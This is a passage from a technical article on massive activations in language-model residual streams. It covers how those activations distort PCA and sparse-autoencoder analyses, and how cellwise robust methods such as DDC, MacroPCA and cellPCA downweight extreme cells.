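They measured dominance with entropy, which is close to zero when one direction has nearly all the squared length and rises as the length spreads over more directions. In the normal model, entropy fell to 0.02 in the middle layers. After the intervention, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. The first token's row, normally at least a hundred times as long as the others, stayed within a factor of two of their length, and the attention sink disappeared.

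Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage reduced the activations' dominance of the first component, and removing all the stages eliminated it. In some models, attention sinks persisted even without this dominance.

This is good evidence of cause, but weaker evidence of what a robust PCA would find, because robust PCA has to work with activations recorded from the original model, not an altered one.

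### Measurements on ten models

The most detailed measurements come from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded the residual stream after the middle layer of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using paragraphs from Wikipedia articles truncated to at most 128 tokens. They centred the data before running PCA. PC1 explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 96% in the two largest Pythia models, 78% in Gemma-2-2B and about 70% in Gemma-2-9B.

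They followed one small model, Pythia-160M, through all its layers, and ran the same texts through three untrained copies with random weights.

| Pythia-160M, output of | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
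| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

In the untrained copies, PC1 never explains more than about 5% of the variance, so training produces its dominance, not the architecture or the text. PC1's share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 93% at layer 12 but 11% at the last layer.

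These shares also depend on text length, as the theorem predicts. Delisle and Tan also measured Pythia-160M on text that filled windows of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens, and PC1's share fell from 88% to 67% to 33%. The ratio of PC1's variance to all the remaining variance fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5. Each roughly fourfold increase in length cut this ratio by a factor of about 3.5 to 4, roughly as expected if the number of extreme rows per text stays constant. A figure such as 97% therefore applies to a model at a particular text length, and short prompts should give the larger shares.

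In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a row's position along PC1 correlates above 0.999 with the row's length, so PC1 is little more than a measure of length there. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations of eight models. Using PC1 alone, the classifiers averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Without PC1, they were as accurate as with the full activations, at 79% to 87%.

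### A high score that hides a poor fit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns several thousand directions, called features, and approximates each activation row as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, and they judge an SAE partly by how much variance it reproduces.

That score is nearly useless if PC1 has almost all the variance. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share. The fraction of variance that an SAE misses then splits into two parts:

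$$\text{missed}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\text{missed}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{missed}_{\text{rest}}.$$

An SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w_1$ is about 0.0011, so any error in the other components is divided by about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The same arithmetic applies to PCA, where an analyst who keeps components until they explain 90% of the variance would stop after one in most of these models.

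PC1 also made the features less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starts, and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 highest-ranked features were shared, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

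An SAE can represent PC1 with one feature along it, or with several that lean away from it in opposite directions and whose sideways parts cancel. Two features that lean 60 degrees to either side do this exactly. The training objective scores these solutions equally, so different runs reach different ones. Deleting one of the leaning features leaves a large uncancelled sideways error, which makes the feature look important. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the weights, which favours features along PC1, sharing among the top 50 features in GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95%.

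Their main remedy, which is simpler, is to subtract each row's projection onto PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the projection back before returning the row to the model. In the models with the problem, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. Replacing the model's activations with SAE output also harmed its predictions less, by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 available features on PC1 for each extreme row.

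For SAEs that are already trained, one remedy is to exclude features that align closely with PC1 from the importance ranking. An experiment tested this by editing five top-ranked features to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". Excluding the PC1-aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs only on rows of ordinary length. In GPT-2, the SAE did as well on ordinary rows as one trained without PC1, but its error on all rows was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than predicting the mean. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE did worse than a standard one even on ordinary rows. A PCA fitted without the extreme rows would also describe those rows badly, but this matters only if its reconstructions go back into the model.

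### Dropping the first position

Massive activations usually occur at the first token, so an obvious fix is to delete that token's row from every text before running PCA. Delisle and Tan tested this on 128 texts and refitted PC1 each time.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.24% | 91.25% |
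| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

The fix works completely in GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual special start token. It barely helps in Pythia or Qwen.

In Qwen, dropping the first position reduced PC1's variance from about 770 times that of all other components combined to about 310 times. The percentages hide this change because both are so close to 100. If the variance of the other components stayed about the same, first tokens supplied roughly 60% of PC1's variance, and the remaining 40% was still more than enough for PC1 to dominate.

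Delisle and Tan do not identify the tokens or coordinates that supply the remainder, but some of their other results narrow the possibilities. First tokens make up about 1.3% of the rows in these short texts, while rows of extreme length make up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 therefore has hardly any extreme rows beyond the first tokens, while Qwen has roughly one extra for every two texts and Pythia-1.4B has more than one extra per text.

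Delisle and Tan found further evidence for this by replacing every token's PC1 value in the running models with the average for its position in the text. This left the prediction loss of GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged, so position alone determines the part of PC1 that affects their predictions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so something other than position must determine which of its tokens get large values.

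Delimiters are the most likely candidates, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations on periods and line breaks in several models. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that the location can depend on the start token. Without a start token, Mistral-7B has massive activations on the first period but not on the first token. With a start token in front of the text, they appear on the start token instead of the period. When the start token comes after the period, they appear on both. A similar shift would explain why PC1 stays dominant in Llama-3.1-8B after the first position is removed, but only if no start token was added. If the massive activations of Qwen-2.5-7B use the same coordinates on every token that has them, as in the models that Sun and colleagues examined, its delimiters and first tokens would pull PC1 in the same direction. Nobody appears to have checked this for Qwen-2.5-7B.

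Gemma-2-2B behaves differently again, and its start token seems to be necessary for PC1's dominance. Excluding all special tokens as well as the first position cut PC1's share from 77% to 15%. When the model was run without a start token, the share was 9% with no exclusions.

The choice of tokens also explains an apparent contradiction between two papers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain fixed shares of the variance in the middle layer.

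| Model | Components for 50% | Components for 70% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |

The models that need only one component have very large values in their middle layers, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest values in the Llama model were between 30 and 40, yet Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference probably comes from which rows each pair of researchers recorded. Li and Subramani kept only the rows for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which leaves out Llama's start token and its massive activations. The GPT-2 and Qwen models have no start token by default, so a noun at the beginning of a sentence is the first token. This must have happened often, because the sentences averaged only 6.5 words.

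Filtering rows by length doesn't require knowing which tokens are extreme. On Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every row more than five times as long as the median row. At layer 7 this removed 0.8% of the rows, about one per 128-token text, and PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median removed the same percentage, so there is a wide gap in length between ordinary and extreme rows. The gap was smaller at layer 30, where a cut-off of 10 still worked but a cut-off of 20 removed nothing and left PC1's share at 75%.

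Training a vision transformer with register tokens, which are extra tokens that hold no part of the image, can move the extreme values into tokens that the analyst leaves out of the PCA. PC1 explained 96% of the variance across image patches in DINOv2, but only 4% in a version trained with register tokens.

These fixes discard whole rows, discard a whole direction, or change the model. None of them downweights a single cell while keeping the rest of its row.

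### An added direction or tilted directions

Extreme values can harm a PCA in two ways. They can add a direction at the top, so that the old PC1 becomes PC2, the old PC2 becomes PC3, and so on. The analyst can fix this by discarding the new PC1. Extreme values can also tilt the remaining directions, so that the new PC2 differs from the old PC1. Discarding the new PC1 doesn't correct this tilt, so avoiding it requires a robust fit from the start.

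Suppose that a share $f$ of the rows, chosen independently of their other content, has the same vector $a\,u$ added to it, where $u$ has length 1. If the clean covariance matrix is $S_0$, the contaminated one is

$$S=S_0+f(1-f)\,a^2\,uu^\top.$$

If $u$ is already a principal direction of the clean data, the other directions stay the same and only change rank. Otherwise, as $a$ grows, PC1 turns towards $u$, and the remaining components approach those PCA would find after removing each row's component along $u$. How much this distorts the clean directions depends on their overlap with $u$. If the clean PC1 has a cosine of 0.1 with $u$, the nearest direction orthogonal to $u$ is about 6 degrees from that PC1. With a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 30 degrees.

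In language models, the overlap between $u$ and the clean directions may well be small, because $u$ is concentrated in a few coordinates out of thousands, and in the LLaMA2 models these were not the outlier dimensions. But the clean directions may also have weight on these coordinates, so the overlap has to be measured.

If the extreme rows are not exactly parallel, they can also produce a second false component, which discarding PC1 does not remove. Suppose one token in 80 has an extreme row of length 1,000, and the ordinary rows have length 10. The ordinary rows have a total variance of about 100, of which their own PC1 might explain 5. If the extreme rows also vary along a line perpendicular to their shared direction, with a standard deviation of 50 (5% of their length), they add 2,500/80 ≈ 31 to the variance along that line, enough to displace the ordinary PC1. With a standard deviation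 of 1% of their length, they would add only about 1.3, which is too little to displace it.

The published evidence clearly shows the first harm, since in all the affected models a single direction becomes the first component and disappears when the extreme rows are removed. One experiment suggests that this direction causes most of the trouble for SAEs. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 before training raised the sharing of important features from 4% to 86%. Removing the first two components gave 90%, and removing 5, 10, 20 or 50 gave between 74% and 84%. If there had been several false components, removing more of them should have helped more. The classifiers that worked as well without PC1 show that the information they need is available outside it.

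Neither result shows that the extreme rows leave the remaining directions unchanged. A classifier can use information from anywhere in the remaining space, so its accuracy would hardly change if PC2 and PC3 rotated within that space. Delisle and Tan did not measure the angles between the remaining components computed with the extreme rows and those computed without them, and neither did Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues or Li and Subramani.

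An analyst could easily run the comparison by fitting $k$ components without the extreme rows and $k+1$ with them, then computing the largest angle from the smaller subspace to the larger. Without the extra component, a direction added by the extreme rows would displace the last clean one, which alone could produce an angle of 90 degrees. An angle near zero would mean that the larger subspace still contains every clean direction. The analyst would then discard PC1 and compare the remaining directions one by one with the clean ones. If they also matched, discarding PC1 would be enough, and a cellwise method would offer little further benefit for that model and layer.

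## How cellPCA weighs each entry

Unlike the remedies described so far, cellPCA weights each cell by how well it matches the fitted subspace, so a token with one enormous value can still help determine the subspace through its thousands of other cells. The method builds on two decades of work and uses two older methods, DetectDeviatingCells (DDC) and MacroPCA, to find its starting point.

### Early versions of the idea

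A few bad cells, scattered at random, spoil most of the rows of a wide table. Statisticians knew of this problem long before they could solve it. In the review by Hubert and colleagues, one author recalls seminar talks in Zürich in the early 1980s that presented it as an open problem.

*Cellwise robust and sparse principal component analysis* (2025) recounts that De la Torre and Black (2003) and then Maronna and Yohai (2008), in *Robust Low-Rank Approximation of Data Matrices With Elementwise Contamination*, approximated the table by a low-dimensional fit and downweighted outlying cells of the residual matrix. Earlier robust methods had downweighted rows. CellPCA also downweights cells with outlying residuals.

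Downweighting is circular because the residuals are informative only if the subspace is roughly right, which requires the bad cells to have low weight already. If the fit starts from ordinary PCA, a component may run through the extreme values, leaving them with near-zero residuals and full weight. A cellwise method therefore needs a way to find suspicious cells before it has a subspace.

### Predicting one cell from the others

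The simplest way to flag outlying cells is to look for extreme values in each column separately. This is fast, but *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) notes that it reliably finds only rather extreme cells, because it ignores the relations between columns. *Detecting Deviating Data Cells* (Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2016) introduced DDC to use those relations.

DDC first subtracts a robust centre from each column and divides by a robust scale. A few huge values hardly affect either number. It temporarily blanks every standardised value beyond 2.576 in magnitude, a limit that 1% of normally distributed values exceed. It then computes a robust correlation for each pair of columns from the remaining cells and keeps the pairs whose correlation is at least 0.5 in magnitude. For each of these pairs, it fits a robust line that predicts one column from the other.

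To predict a cell, DDC takes the values in the same row from every column correlated with the cell's own, converts each into a prediction with the fitted line, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to stronger correlations. The average also includes the cell's own value, unless DDC has blanked it. Averaging tends to make the predictions too small, so DDC rescales them column by column. It then subtracts the prediction from the observed value, divides by the robust scale of these differences in that column, and flags the cell if the result exceeds 2.576 in magnitude.

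Suppose a cell has a standardised value of −1.5, which is unremarkable. Three other columns each correlate with its column at 0.8, and each predicts a value of 1.5 for this row. The weighted average, including the cell itself with weight 1, is

$$\frac{3\times 0.8\times 1.5-1.5}{3\times 0.8+1}\approx 0.62.$$

Ignoring the rescaling, the cell is 2.12 below its prediction. If differences in this column typically have a scale of 0.5, the standardised residual is −4.2 and DDC flags the cell. A value of 1.5 would have been equally large but would have matched the other columns perfectly.

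Two columns alone may not reveal which of two cells is wrong. If height and weight usually rise together, a row with a small height and a large weight breaks the pattern, but either number could be wrong. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche point out that additional correlated columns can show which one it is, because only one of the two cells will fit them. More columns can therefore make detection easier, which is encouraging for a matrix with 4,096 of them.

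DDC relies on pairs of columns because a row is less likely to be clean across a larger group. If 10% of cells are bad at random, a pair of columns is clean in 81% of the rows, but a group of twenty is clean in only 12%, which leaves too few good rows for a robust regression on all twenty at once. When the table has more than about 1,000 columns, DDC predicts each column only from those most correlated with it.

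If a column has no partner with a correlation of at least 0.5, DDC can predict each cell only from its own value. An ordinary cell then matches its prediction, while the prediction for a cell that DDC has blanked is the column's robust centre. DDC can therefore flag only the cells that the simple column check already finds. How often this would happen in a residual stream depends on the model and the layer. DDC would still flag massive activations, which any column check finds, but it could miss subtler outliers.

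Flagging cells can identify which entries make a row unusual. In records of male mortality in France from 1816 to 2010, a robust PCA that judges whole rows marked certain years as unusual. DDC, which flags cells, located the ages responsible, which were infants in the early years and young men during the wars. *RobPy* (2024) provides the method in Python, including a function that checks new rows against an existing fit.

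*Challenges of cellwise outliers* compares DDC with cellHandler, which is better at finding complex outliers but is slower and needs assumptions that DDC doesn't. DDC does assume that the centre of each column's distribution is roughly normal, so Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche recommend transforming strongly skewed columns first.

### MacroPCA

*MacroPCA* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2018) combines DDC with a robust PCA that scores whole rows. DDC flags suspicious cells, supplies a replacement value for each, and makes a first list of suspicious rows. To find the half of the rows closest to the bulk of the data, MacroPCA then projects the rows onto up to 250 lines, each through two data points, and scores each row by its largest robust distance from the centre on any line.

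MacroPCA replaces the suspicious cells in the selected rows with DDC's predictions. It leaves the cells of outlying rows as they are, because repairing them could make a truly unusual row look normal. It then alternates between running classical PCA on the selected rows and replacing their suspicious and missing cells with the values predicted by the new subspace. It stops when the subspace barely rotates from one round to the next, or after 20 rounds at most.

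The half-sample was a precaution, but it leaves out good data, so MacroPCA measures how far every row lies from the subspace, readmits the rows within a cutoff, and runs PCA again on this larger set. The R package cellWise (*Analyzing Data with Cellwise Outliers*), by Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues, includes both DDC and MacroPCA.

MacroPCA shares a weakness with any method that cleans the data first. DDC decides which cells are suspicious before any subspace is fitted, and that list stays fixed while the subspace changes. A cell can disagree with its most correlated columns and still fit the final subspace, or agree with them and fit it poorly. The decision is also binary, so a cell with a residual of 2.5 is left untouched while one with a residual of 2.6 is replaced. The review by Hubert and colleagues describes a general move in the field towards finding outliers and fitting the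 model at the same time, which tends to identify the harmful cells more accurately.

### The objective

Centofanti and colleagues took this step for PCA with cellPCA, which appeared in the journal *Technometrics* in 2026. As before, $r_{ij}=x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}$ is the cellwise residual. Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the cell is observed and 0 if it is missing, let $m_i$ be the number of observed cells in row $i$, and let $m$ be the number in the whole table. CellPCA first condenses each row's residuals into one number,

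$$t_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_{ij}\,\hat\sigma_{1,j}^2\,\rho_1\!\left(\frac{r_{ij}}{\hat\sigma_{1,j}}\right)},$$

and then minimises

$$L=\frac{\hat\sigma_2^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\rho_2\!\left(\frac{t_i}{\hat\sigma_2}\right).$$

Here $\hat\sigma_{1,j}$ is a robust scale for the residuals in column $j$, and $\hat\sigma_2$ is a robust scale for the row values $t_i$. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ both squared their inputs, the scales would cancel and the formula would reduce to the ordinary PCA sum, up to a constant.

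CellPCA replaces squared losses with functions that level off. The inner loss $\rho_1$ limits how much one cell can distort the fit, and the outer loss $\rho_2$ limits how much one row can. If $\rho_2$ were a square and $\rho_1$ were unchanged, the method would still resist bad cells but would have no separate defence against a row that deviates moderately in many cells.

Both losses have the same shape, which is easiest to describe through the slope $\psi$:

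$$\psi(z)=\begin{cases} z & 0\le z\le 1.5\\ q_1\tanh\bigl(q_2(4-z)\bigr) & 1.5\le z\le 4\\ 0 & z\ge 4\end{cases}$$

with $q_1\approx 1.541$ and $q_2\approx 0.862$. For negative $z$ the slope has the opposite sign. The two constants make the pieces join smoothly at 1.5. Up to that point the loss is $z^2/2$, as in ordinary PCA. It then grows more and more slowly, and from 4 onwards it stays at about 3.76. A residual of 4 scale units and one of 4,000 cost exactly the same, so the fit gains nothing by bending towards the larger one.

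### From losses to weights

Differentiating $L$ with respect to a residual gives, up to a constant, the residual times two factors:

$$w_{ij}^{\text{cell}}=\frac{\psi(r_{ij}/\hat\sigma_{1,j})}{r_{ij}/\hat\sigma_{1,j}},\qquad w_i^{\text{row}}=\frac{\psi(t_i/\hat\sigma_2)}{t_i/\hat\sigma_2}.$$

A weighted sum of squares has the same derivative as cellPCA's objective if the weight of each cell is $w_{ij}=m_{ij}\,w_{ij}^{\text{cell}}\,w_i^{\text{row}}$. CellPCA can therefore use weighted least squares, and the weights show how much each cell counted in the fit.

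For a standardised residual of 3, the slope is $1.541\times\tanh(0.862)\approx 1.07$. Dividing the slope by the residual gives a cell weight of about 0.36.

| Standardised residual | Cell weight |
|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 2.57 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 3.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

The row weight comes from the same table, with $t_i/\hat\sigma_2$ in place of the standardised residual. A cell with a standardised residual of 3, in a row where $t_i/\hat\sigma_2$ is 2, gets a weight of 0.36 × 0.72, or about 0.26.

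### Fitting by repeated least squares

CellPCA starts from MacroPCA's centre and subspace. It computes the residuals from this first fit and uses them to estimate the scales $\hat\sigma_{1,j}$ and $\hat\sigma_2$, which then stay fixed. The estimates are M-scales, which use a bounded loss so that a minority of huge residuals cannot inflate them.

The fitted row is $\hat x_i=\mu+Vu_i$, where $\mu$ is the centre, the $k$ columns of $V$ are the loadings (the directions that span the subspace), and $u_i$ holds the row's $k$ scores (its coordinates within the subspace). Each round updates the centre, loadings and scores in turn, then recomputes the weights.

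A row's new scores come from a weighted regression of its cells on the loadings,

$$u_i=(V^\top W_iV)^{-1}V^\top W_i(x_i-\mu),$$

where $W_i$ is a diagonal matrix with the weights of that row's cells. If one cell in 4,096 has weight 0, the other 4,095 determine the scores. The loadings for column $j$ come from the mirror image of this calculation, a weighted regression of that column on the scores. The centre of column $j$ is the weighted average of what remains after subtracting $Vu_i$.

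Centofanti and colleagues prove that no round can raise the objective. The argument treats $L$ as a function of the squared residuals $z_{ij}=r_{ij}^2$. As a squared residual grows, its weight can only shrink or stay the same, so $L$ rises ever more slowly. In other words, $L$ is concave in the $z_{ij}$, and a concave function never lies above its tangent plane:

$$L(z^{\text{new}})\le L(z^{\text{old}})+C\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left(z_{ij}^{\text{new}}-z_{ij}^{\text{old}}\right),$$

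where $C$ is a positive constant and the $w_{ij}$ are the weights from the old fit. The least-squares updates cannot increase the weighted sum of squared residuals, so the last term is zero or negative and $L$ cannot go up.

Because $L$ is never negative, its values must converge. They need not converge to the lowest possible value, since a bounded loss can have several local minima. If the initial subspace already passes through the extreme cells, the updates could leave it there, so the cautious start with DDC and MacroPCA matters.

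CellPCA also allows at most 25% of the cells in a column to have weight 0. Without this limit, a fit could look excellent only because it ignored most of a hard-to-fit column.

### Missing cells and replacement values

A missing cell has $m_{ij}=0$, so it drops out of every sum while the rest of its row stays in. MacroPCA, which supplies the initial estimate, assumes that cells are missing at random, meaning that whether a cell is missing may depend on other cells in its row but not on the value it would have had. It can handle many missing cells. In the MacroPCA paper, Hubert and colleagues fit four components to 20,000 stars with 21 measurements each, although half the cells are missing and 85% of the rows have at least one gap.

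An activation matrix normally has no missing cells, because a model computes every coordinate for every token. Gaps appear only when the analyst introduces them, for example by joining tables that cover different sets of coordinates, or by storing the numbers in a 16-bit format that turns anything larger than 65,504 into infinity. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, produce whole rows of no interest rather than missing cells, and the analyst should delete those rows.

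Marking cells as missing is most useful for those already known to be massive, such as coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token in LLaMA2-13B. Choosing cells by position is compatible with the missing-at-random assumption if the value each cell would have had without the spike is unrelated to its position. Blanking everything above a low threshold violates this assumption, because it would remove the upper tail of the ordinary values and make the column look less variable than it is.

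After the fit, cellPCA can also produce a cleaned table. It moves each observed cell towards its fitted value by an amount that depends on the cell weight:

$$x_{ij}^{\text{imp}}=\hat x_{ij}+w_{ij}^{\text{cell}}\,(x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}).$$

A cell with weight 1 stays the same, a cell with weight 0.36 keeps 36% of its residual, and a cell that is missing or has weight 0 takes the fitted value. Filling in values this way is called imputation. Once the fit has converged, projecting a cleaned row onto the subspace gives the same point $\hat x_i$ as before.

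### When to call a cell an outlier

The weights change gradually, but listing outliers requires a cutoff. Centofanti and colleagues use 2.57, the same 99% limit as in DDC. A cell at this cutoff still has a weight of 0.51, so a flagged cell can still affect the fit.

For activations, this cutoff flags far too many cells to detect massive values on its own. If the residuals were normal, 1% of cells would exceed it. A matrix of 4,096 tokens by 4,096 coordinates would then have about 168,000 flagged cells, while LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations in a text of that length. Sorting the flagged cells by the size of their standardised residuals makes the massive activations easy to find, because their residuals are in the hundreds or thousands. Subtler outliers are harder to separate from the ordinary tail, and activations with heavier tails than a normal distribution would add more flags.

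MacroPCA can apply a stored fit to a new row, so an analyst doesn't have to refit for each new text. It first blanks the cells that are extreme in their column, then alternates between projecting the row and refilling those cells. An analyst could fit on a sample of tokens and screen others as they arrive.

### Choosing the rank

The analyst has to choose the number of components $k$, and the choice affects which cells look suspicious. As in ordinary PCA, the analyst can use a plot of the eigenvalues or a threshold such as 80% of the variance, but MacroPCA computes these from the selected rows after replacing their suspicious cells. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which one huge component meets the threshold by itself. MacroPCA considers at most 10 components by default, so anyone repeating an analysis like Lee and Vijayan's study of word tasks, which kept 30, would have to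 raise the limit.

If $k$ is too small, real structure ends up in the residuals, and tokens that share an uncommon but meaningful pattern might have many flagged cells. If $k$ is too large, a spare component can align with the extreme values, which then have small residuals and keep full weight. In the three-coordinate example at the start, a single component aligned with the cell with the added 100 in this way. Fitting several values of $k$ and comparing the flagged cells would reveal either problem.

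### The directions inside the subspace

Finding the subspace exactly does not determine the principal directions within it. A row that lies in the subspace but far from the other rows can disturb these directions, even though it has no large residuals. Statisticians call such a row a good leverage point, where "good" means only that it does not distort the subspace.

The MacroPCA paper demonstrates the effect with 100 points in three dimensions, where two components explain 90% of the variance. After Hubert and colleagues replaced 20 of the points with good leverage points, classical PCA within the fitted plane gave directions far from the true ones, although the plane itself was right. A robust estimate of the covariance within the plane gave directions almost identical to the true ones.

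That robust estimate is DetMCD, a fast version of the minimum covariance determinant. It looks for the subset of rows, at least half of them, that forms the tightest cloud, and computes the covariance from those rows. CellPCA also uses DetMCD to find its principal directions. DetMCD is practical here because the scores have only $k$ columns rather than thousands.

The analyst can find leverage points through the score distance, which measures how far a row lies from the centre within the subspace:

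$$\mathrm{SD}_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{u_{ij}^2}{\hat\lambda_j}}.$$

Here the scores $u_{ij}$ are measured from the robust centre along the final directions, and $\hat\lambda_j$ are the robust eigenvalues. Plotting this quantity against each row's distance from the subspace separates rows that are extreme within the subspace from rows that lie far from it. First tokens would be worth looking for on such a plot, because even with their massive cells downweighted, their other cells could still place them far out along an ordinary direction. Only the robust step inside the subspace would then keep them from distorting PC1.

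### Three cases worked through by reasoning

The following cases apply the formulas, without experiments, to kinds of extreme value that occur in transformers. They assume that the initial estimate is sound and, for simplicity, that ordinary residuals have a scale of 1 in every column.

Suppose one coordinate of one token has a value of 2,000 and the other 4,095 cells in its row follow the usual pattern. DDC immediately sets the cell to missing because it is extreme in its column, then replaces it with a prediction. In cellPCA, the cell's standardised residual is about 2,000, so its weight is 0 and only the other cells determine the row's scores.

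The row keeps its influence because the huge cell barely changes the row weight. The cell contributes 3.76 to the sum inside $t_i$, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary cell. In a row of 4,096 cells, this raises $t_i$ by less than 0.1%. With a squared loss, the same cell would have contributed two million. For this kind of value, cellPCA can flag the extreme entry without distorting the principal directions.

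Suppose the same two coordinates reach 1,000 on the first token of every 4,096-token text. Because they rise together in fixed proportions, one extra component could reproduce both. Would the fit replace an ordinary component with this one?

With a squared loss, reproducing the two spikes lowers the loss by $2\times 1{,}000^2/2$, or one million, per text. Dropping an ordinary component with variance $\lambda$ raises it by about $\lambda/2$ per token, or $2{,}048\,\lambda$ per text. Ordinary PCA therefore drops a component to fit the spikes if its variance is below about 490. With the bounded loss, the spikes add at most 7.5 per text, so dropping a component to fit them lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is below 0.004. Any component worth keeping has a far larger variance, so the spikes stay out of the subspace and have a weight of 0.

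DDC removes extreme values before it computes correlations, so it would not learn to predict one coordinate's spike from the other's, even though the two spike together. If it did, each spike would make the other look normal.

CellPCA works less well on short prompts. With ten tokens per prompt, the threshold for $\lambda$ rises from 0.004 to 1.5, so cellPCA could lose a component that barely exceeds the noise. With three tokens per prompt, a third of the cells in both columns are extreme, which exceeds the 25% cap, so cellPCA could not give all of them a weight of 0. Removing first tokens beforehand would be safer.

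How the method treats the first token also depends on the other cells in its row. If they are ordinary, the row contributes to the fit like any other. If many of them also deviate, each loses weight, $t_i$ rises, and the row weight can fall too. The method then treats the token more like an outlying row.

If a coordinate is large for every token but nearly constant, centring removes it. An outlier dimension whose values vary widely is harder to handle. For example, its standard deviation might be 100 while the other 4,095 columns have a standard deviation of 1. DDC divides each column by its own robust scale, so a value of 150 becomes an unremarkable 1.5. DDC therefore flags nothing, and every cell keeps a weight near 1.

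The column still dominates the fit. Its variance of 10,000 is 71% of the total, so PC1 points almost exactly along it. The cellwise loss and the separate step for the directions don't change this, because the column varies this much across most rows. The result is correct by the definition of PCA, but it may be of little use to someone looking for structure shared by many coordinates.

The remedy is to divide each column by a robust scale before the fit. MacroPCA offers this as an option, and CellRCov, a robust covariance estimator that builds on cellPCA, includes it as a regular step. In the example, the outlier dimension would then have the same variance as every other column and would influence PC1 only through its correlations.

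The scale has to be robust because a single extreme cell can inflate a column's ordinary standard deviation. One value of 2,000 among 4,096 tokens raises it from 1 to about 31. Dividing by 31 would shrink the column's normal variation so much that it would barely affect the analysis, while the extreme cell would still lie 64 standard deviations from the mean. A robust scale stays close to 1, so the normal values keep their size and the extreme cell remains easy to flag.

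Scaling also makes the components describe variation relative to each coordinate's usual spread, so a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. If the coordinates that hardly vary contain mostly noise, scaling amplifies it. An analyst who wants to know where the raw activations vary most should leave the columns unscaled, though the answer may be an outlier dimension.

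## Other ways to separate extreme entries from the components

CellPCA's bounded loss can have several local minima, so the result depends on the starting fit. The analyst also has to choose the number of components in advance. Principal component pursuit (PCP) needs neither a starting fit nor a preset number of components.

### Principal component pursuit

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, split a matrix $M$ into a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$, whose cells are mostly zero, by solving

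$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M.$$

The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the cells of $S$. These sums replace the rank of $L$ and the number of nonzero cells in $S$, which are much harder to minimise. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The nonzero cells of $S$ are the flagged cells, and an ordinary PCA of $L$ gives the principal directions.

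Some matrices have no meaningful split into a low-rank part and a sparse part. For example, a matrix with a 1 in one cell and 0 in all the others is both sparse and of rank one. The recovery theorem rules out such cases with two conditions.

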